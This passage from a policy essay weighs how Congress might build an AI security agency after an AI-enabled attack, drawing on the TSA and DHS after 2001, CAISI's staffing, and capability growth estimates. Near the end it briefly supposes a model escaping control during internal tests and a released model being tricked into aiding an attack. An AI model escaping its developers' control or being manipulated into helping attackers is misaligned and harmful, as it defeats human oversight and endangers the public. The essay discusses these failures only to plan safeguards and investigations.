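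When Anthropic announced Mythos, the British institute was the only government body outside the United States with access to the model, and it published findings six days later (The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*). This is good evidence for building an evaluation team early. But CAISI also existed, and it seems to have tested Mythos days before the administration took the model offline and to have had little influence on that decision. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. Hiring evaluators early does not help much if officials can ignore their findings and keep them from the public.

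CAISI would need far fewer people than the TSA did. IFP thinks CAISI needs $84 million a year to do all its work under the administration's AI plan, or $26 million for a basic version. About $52 million of the $84 million would go to its four main lines of work. At IFP's estimate of $350,000 per employee, including overhead, that would pay for roughly 150 people. The TSA hired more than 56,000 screeners in its first year or so, and its recruitment contract alone cost $741 million, almost nine times the larger yearly budget IFP gives for CAISI.

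Cost is therefore a weak reason to wait. The hard part is recruiting 150 people whom AI companies also want. An attack might persuade more experts to take a pay cut, but the early history of DHS gives reason to doubt it, since very few of the FBI's cybersecurity staff agreed to move there.

Contractors could fill some of the gap, as they did at the TSA. By early 2024 the British institute was working with more than 20 outside organizations. At least one of them, ARC Evals, had also tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic. An agency that relied on contractors would need enough experts of its own to judge their work. The TSA did not have enough when it hired contractors to do its recruiting.

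### The 2001 clock

Suppose an AI-enabled attack occurs and Congress follows the schedule of 2001. The president signs the law creating the agency on day 69, and the agency has its full staff a year later, on day 434. If Congress also creates a department, the department takes over the agency on day 536, and AI companies keep releasing better models throughout this period.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks progress by the length of task that a model can complete half the time, with length defined as the time a skilled person would need. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024 and about every 196 days over the full record since 2019. The UK institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives a doubling time of 4.2 months, based on tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time. Four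 months is a reasonable middle estimate.

At that rate, 434 days contain about 3.56 doublings, which is about a 12-fold increase. The table shows the same calculation for the other dates and for METR's faster and slower rates.

| Day | Step on the 2001 schedule | Doubling every 196 days | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Attack | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 69 | Law signed | 1.3 times | 1.5 times | 1.7 times |
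| 434 | Agency fully staffed | 4.6 times | 12 times | 29 times |
| 536 | Department takes over | 6.7 times | 21 times | 65 times |

If the best model on the day of the attack could do tasks that take a person two working days, then at the middle rate its successors could do tasks of almost five working weeks by the time the agency was fully staffed, and more than eight weeks by the time the department opened. These are extrapolations, and the range is wide. METR corrected its method in March 2026, which cut recent models' results by up to 20 percent, and it calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The attack could also change the trend, for instance if companies or the government halted development.

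A twelvefold increase in task length does not make a model twelve times as dangerous. The measure is based mostly on computing tasks, and a model needs to succeed only half the time to be considered capable of tasks of a given length. Better models also help people find and fix weaknesses in their own systems.

The calculation does show a problem with writing technical details into law. ATSA could require 40 hours of classroom training for screeners because guns and knives would be much the same a year later. If an AI law named a particular test on day 69, models would be doing tasks eight times as long by the time the agency finished hiring. Every new model might then pass the test, so it would no longer help evaluators tell which were dangerous. A threshold based on the cost of training could also become outdated if companies found cheaper ways to build equally capable models. Ilott and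 Leung call evaluation a new science with no single decisive test, which is another reason to leave the choice of tests to the agency.

Duties that don't depend on a model's abilities would last longer. A company can report incidents, admit inspectors and keep the ability to shut down a system whether its models can work for an hour or a month at a time. Congress could write those duties into the law and require the agency to update the technical thresholds regularly.

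### What a deadline can force

A deadline works best when an agency can meet it by spending more. The TSA met its staffing deadline that way, but it could not get enough baggage machines made and installed by the end of 2002. Experienced evaluators, like the machines, are hard to get quickly even with more money. Even with the prime minister's support and a worldwide search, the UK had just over 30 technical researchers after 11 months. A new American agency might do better because it could start with CAISI's staff, but a legal requirement for hundreds of evaluators within a year would pressure it to lower its hiring standards.

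Congress could set deadlines for completing tasks rather than for reaching headcounts. It could require the agency to start receiving incident reports within weeks, test its first models within several months and add harder kinds of testing later. The British record makes that schedule look feasible, though the AI companies gave the institute access to their models voluntarily. Congress could also allow extensions case by case, as it did for airports that could not meet ATSA's baggage deadline.

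After an attack, Congress would also have to decide what happens if the deadline for reviewing a model passes while the testers and the company still disagree. Trump's order of June 2026 gives the government up to 30 days to examine a model, while an earlier draft allowed 90. The 30-day limit protects companies from delay, but the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, points out that officials and developers may disagree about how serious a weakness is or how to fix it, and that repairs also take time.

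### Rules without public comment

The best argument for an exemption from notice and comment is that the FAA failed to finish its rule on screening companies in more than four years. Four years would be 12 doublings at the middle rate, if the trend lasted that long. An agency that found a dangerous flaw in a widely used model could hardly spend months collecting comments before it acted.

But the government would lose more by skipping public comment on AI rules than it did by skipping it on airport screening. Officials had years of audits of the checkpoints, whereas AI companies keep much of what they know about their models secret. Commenters could point out that a rule would be unworkable or would miss the most dangerous systems. Companies would probably also use their comments to argue for weaker rules, so the agency would need its own experts to judge their claims.

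The government can also already act fast in some cases. In 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. By Transformer's account, the decision resulted from a struggle for influence among presidential advisers and business leaders. An exemption from public comment would not have made it better informed.

A temporary exemption would avoid much of this trade-off. The agency could issue an urgent rule immediately, but the rule would expire after, say, six months unless the agency had put it through notice and comment. ATSA set no such limit on the TSA's urgent rules. With one, the TSA would have had to explain its emergency measures to the public once the emergency had eased.

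### A small body with authority, or a merger

The response to Mythos repeated some of Tom Ridge's troubles as coordinator. Transformer cites a Politico list of seven officials who weighed in at the start, including the treasury secretary and the national cyber director. CAISI's head joined technical meetings the following Monday, but nobody in the government or at the companies is legally required to listen to CAISI. In August CNN described turf wars and slow legislation in Washington, and quoted an AI policy expert who called the situation "somewhat of a mess".

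Trump's Super Intelligence Force will recommend ways to improve the government's response, including by using powers that agencies already have, according to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026). Its recommendations could settle which agency leads after an incident, but, as with Ridge, only while the President backs his coordinator against the Cabinet.

A merger would probably help less with AI than it did at the border, where customs and immigration inspectors did overlapping work. The agencies involved in AI security mostly bring different skills. CAISI tests models, CISA protects networks, the NSA understands cyberattacks, and the Energy Department knows about nuclear weapons and has supercomputers. CAISI can borrow a weapons expert without taking over a laboratory. Moving whole agencies into an AI department would also bring in their older missions, and after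 2001 such missions lost staff time and money when agencies took on new security duties.

Giving CAISI legal authority looks more useful than giving it more agencies. According to Transformer, members of the House have also discussed moving it from the Commerce Department to the departments of Energy, War (formerly Defense) or State. Commerce's main mission is economic growth, which can conflict with safety, much as the FAA's job of promoting air travel conflicted with policing it. Kratsios wants the center to concentrate on technical standards, the specialty of its parent institute. His view shows the risk in enlarging an existing body, because the parent may steer it back toward older work.

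Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political aides could change or suppress unwelcome findings, while others think the arrangement could bring the center more attention and money. The British institute's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister, and the institute still publishes research, so close ties to political leaders need not prevent evaluators from publishing. CAISI lost its freedom to publish in June, so restoring that freedom would matter more than where the center sits within the government.

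### Finding the cause first

Congress passed ATSA before anyone had established how the hijackers got their weapons aboard, and the 9/11 Commission published its final report 1,045 days after the attacks. If Congress waited that long after an AI attack, it would be writing rules for models that companies had long since replaced.

After an attack, Congress would still need to know what kind of failure had occurred. If thieves stole a model and removed its safeguards, companies would need better protection against theft. If a customer tricked a released model into helping with an attack, stricter testing before release might have prevented it. If a model escaped during a company's own tests, companies would need controls on internal use, since a review before release would come too late. Congress could easily pass the wrong remedy in the first ten weeks, because several of the bills of 2026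 would mainly cover models that companies offer to the public.

A quick technical inquiry could run alongside emergency measures. The Super Intelligence Force has 120 days for its first report. An inquiry of that length, starting on the day of an attack, would finish 51 days after a law enacted on the 2001 schedule. That would be too late to shape the law but early enough to change the agency's first rules, if the law allows changes. Mineta banned small blades the day after the attacks, which shows that officials can close an obvious gap without waiting for an inquiry or a new agency.

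To work this fast, investigators would have to be in place beforehand. Britain is setting aside £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents where AI agents act outside their owners' control, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). The ROOT CAUSE Act would create a US board that could investigate incidents but not respond to them. Either body would get practice from smaller incidents, and Congress would learn more about likely causes from its reports than lawmakers knew about the checkpoints in 2001.

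### Whether a flawed agency is better than none

Supporters of quick legislation can accept most of these criticisms and still prefer to act. The TSA's third employee recalled in HuffPost that the day after Bush signed ATSA, the whole agency could attend a single meeting at the Transportation Department. One year later it had federal screeners at every airport where the law required them. The agency overpaid contractors and let many screeners start before their background checks were complete, but it also screened most checked bags for explosives years before a more orderly plan could have.

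An AI security agency could also be useful before it has all the staff and powers it needs. Thirty evaluators who find one serious flaw before a model's release could be worth many times their cost, even if the agency needs 300. An agency that only collected incident reports could still warn other companies about a danger while Congress debated stronger powers.

The reply is weaker if the agency's faults are hard to correct. Congress relaxed the baggage deadline and undid most of Chertoff's reorganization of FEMA. But it left more than 100 committees and subcommittees overseeing DHS, because reform would have taken power from committee leaders. Creating an agency in a hurry can also persuade the public that the government has solved the problem, which makes it easier to put off correcting the agency's faults.

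Congress could reduce that risk by having the agency's broadest emergency powers expire after the inquiry has reported. Members would then have to vote again to keep those powers, once they knew more about the attack. The Homeland Security Act set a precedent by giving DHS only temporary authority to write its own personnel rules. A divided Congress could let useful powers lapse along with the bad ones, so the duties to report incidents and admit inspectors should be permanent from the start.
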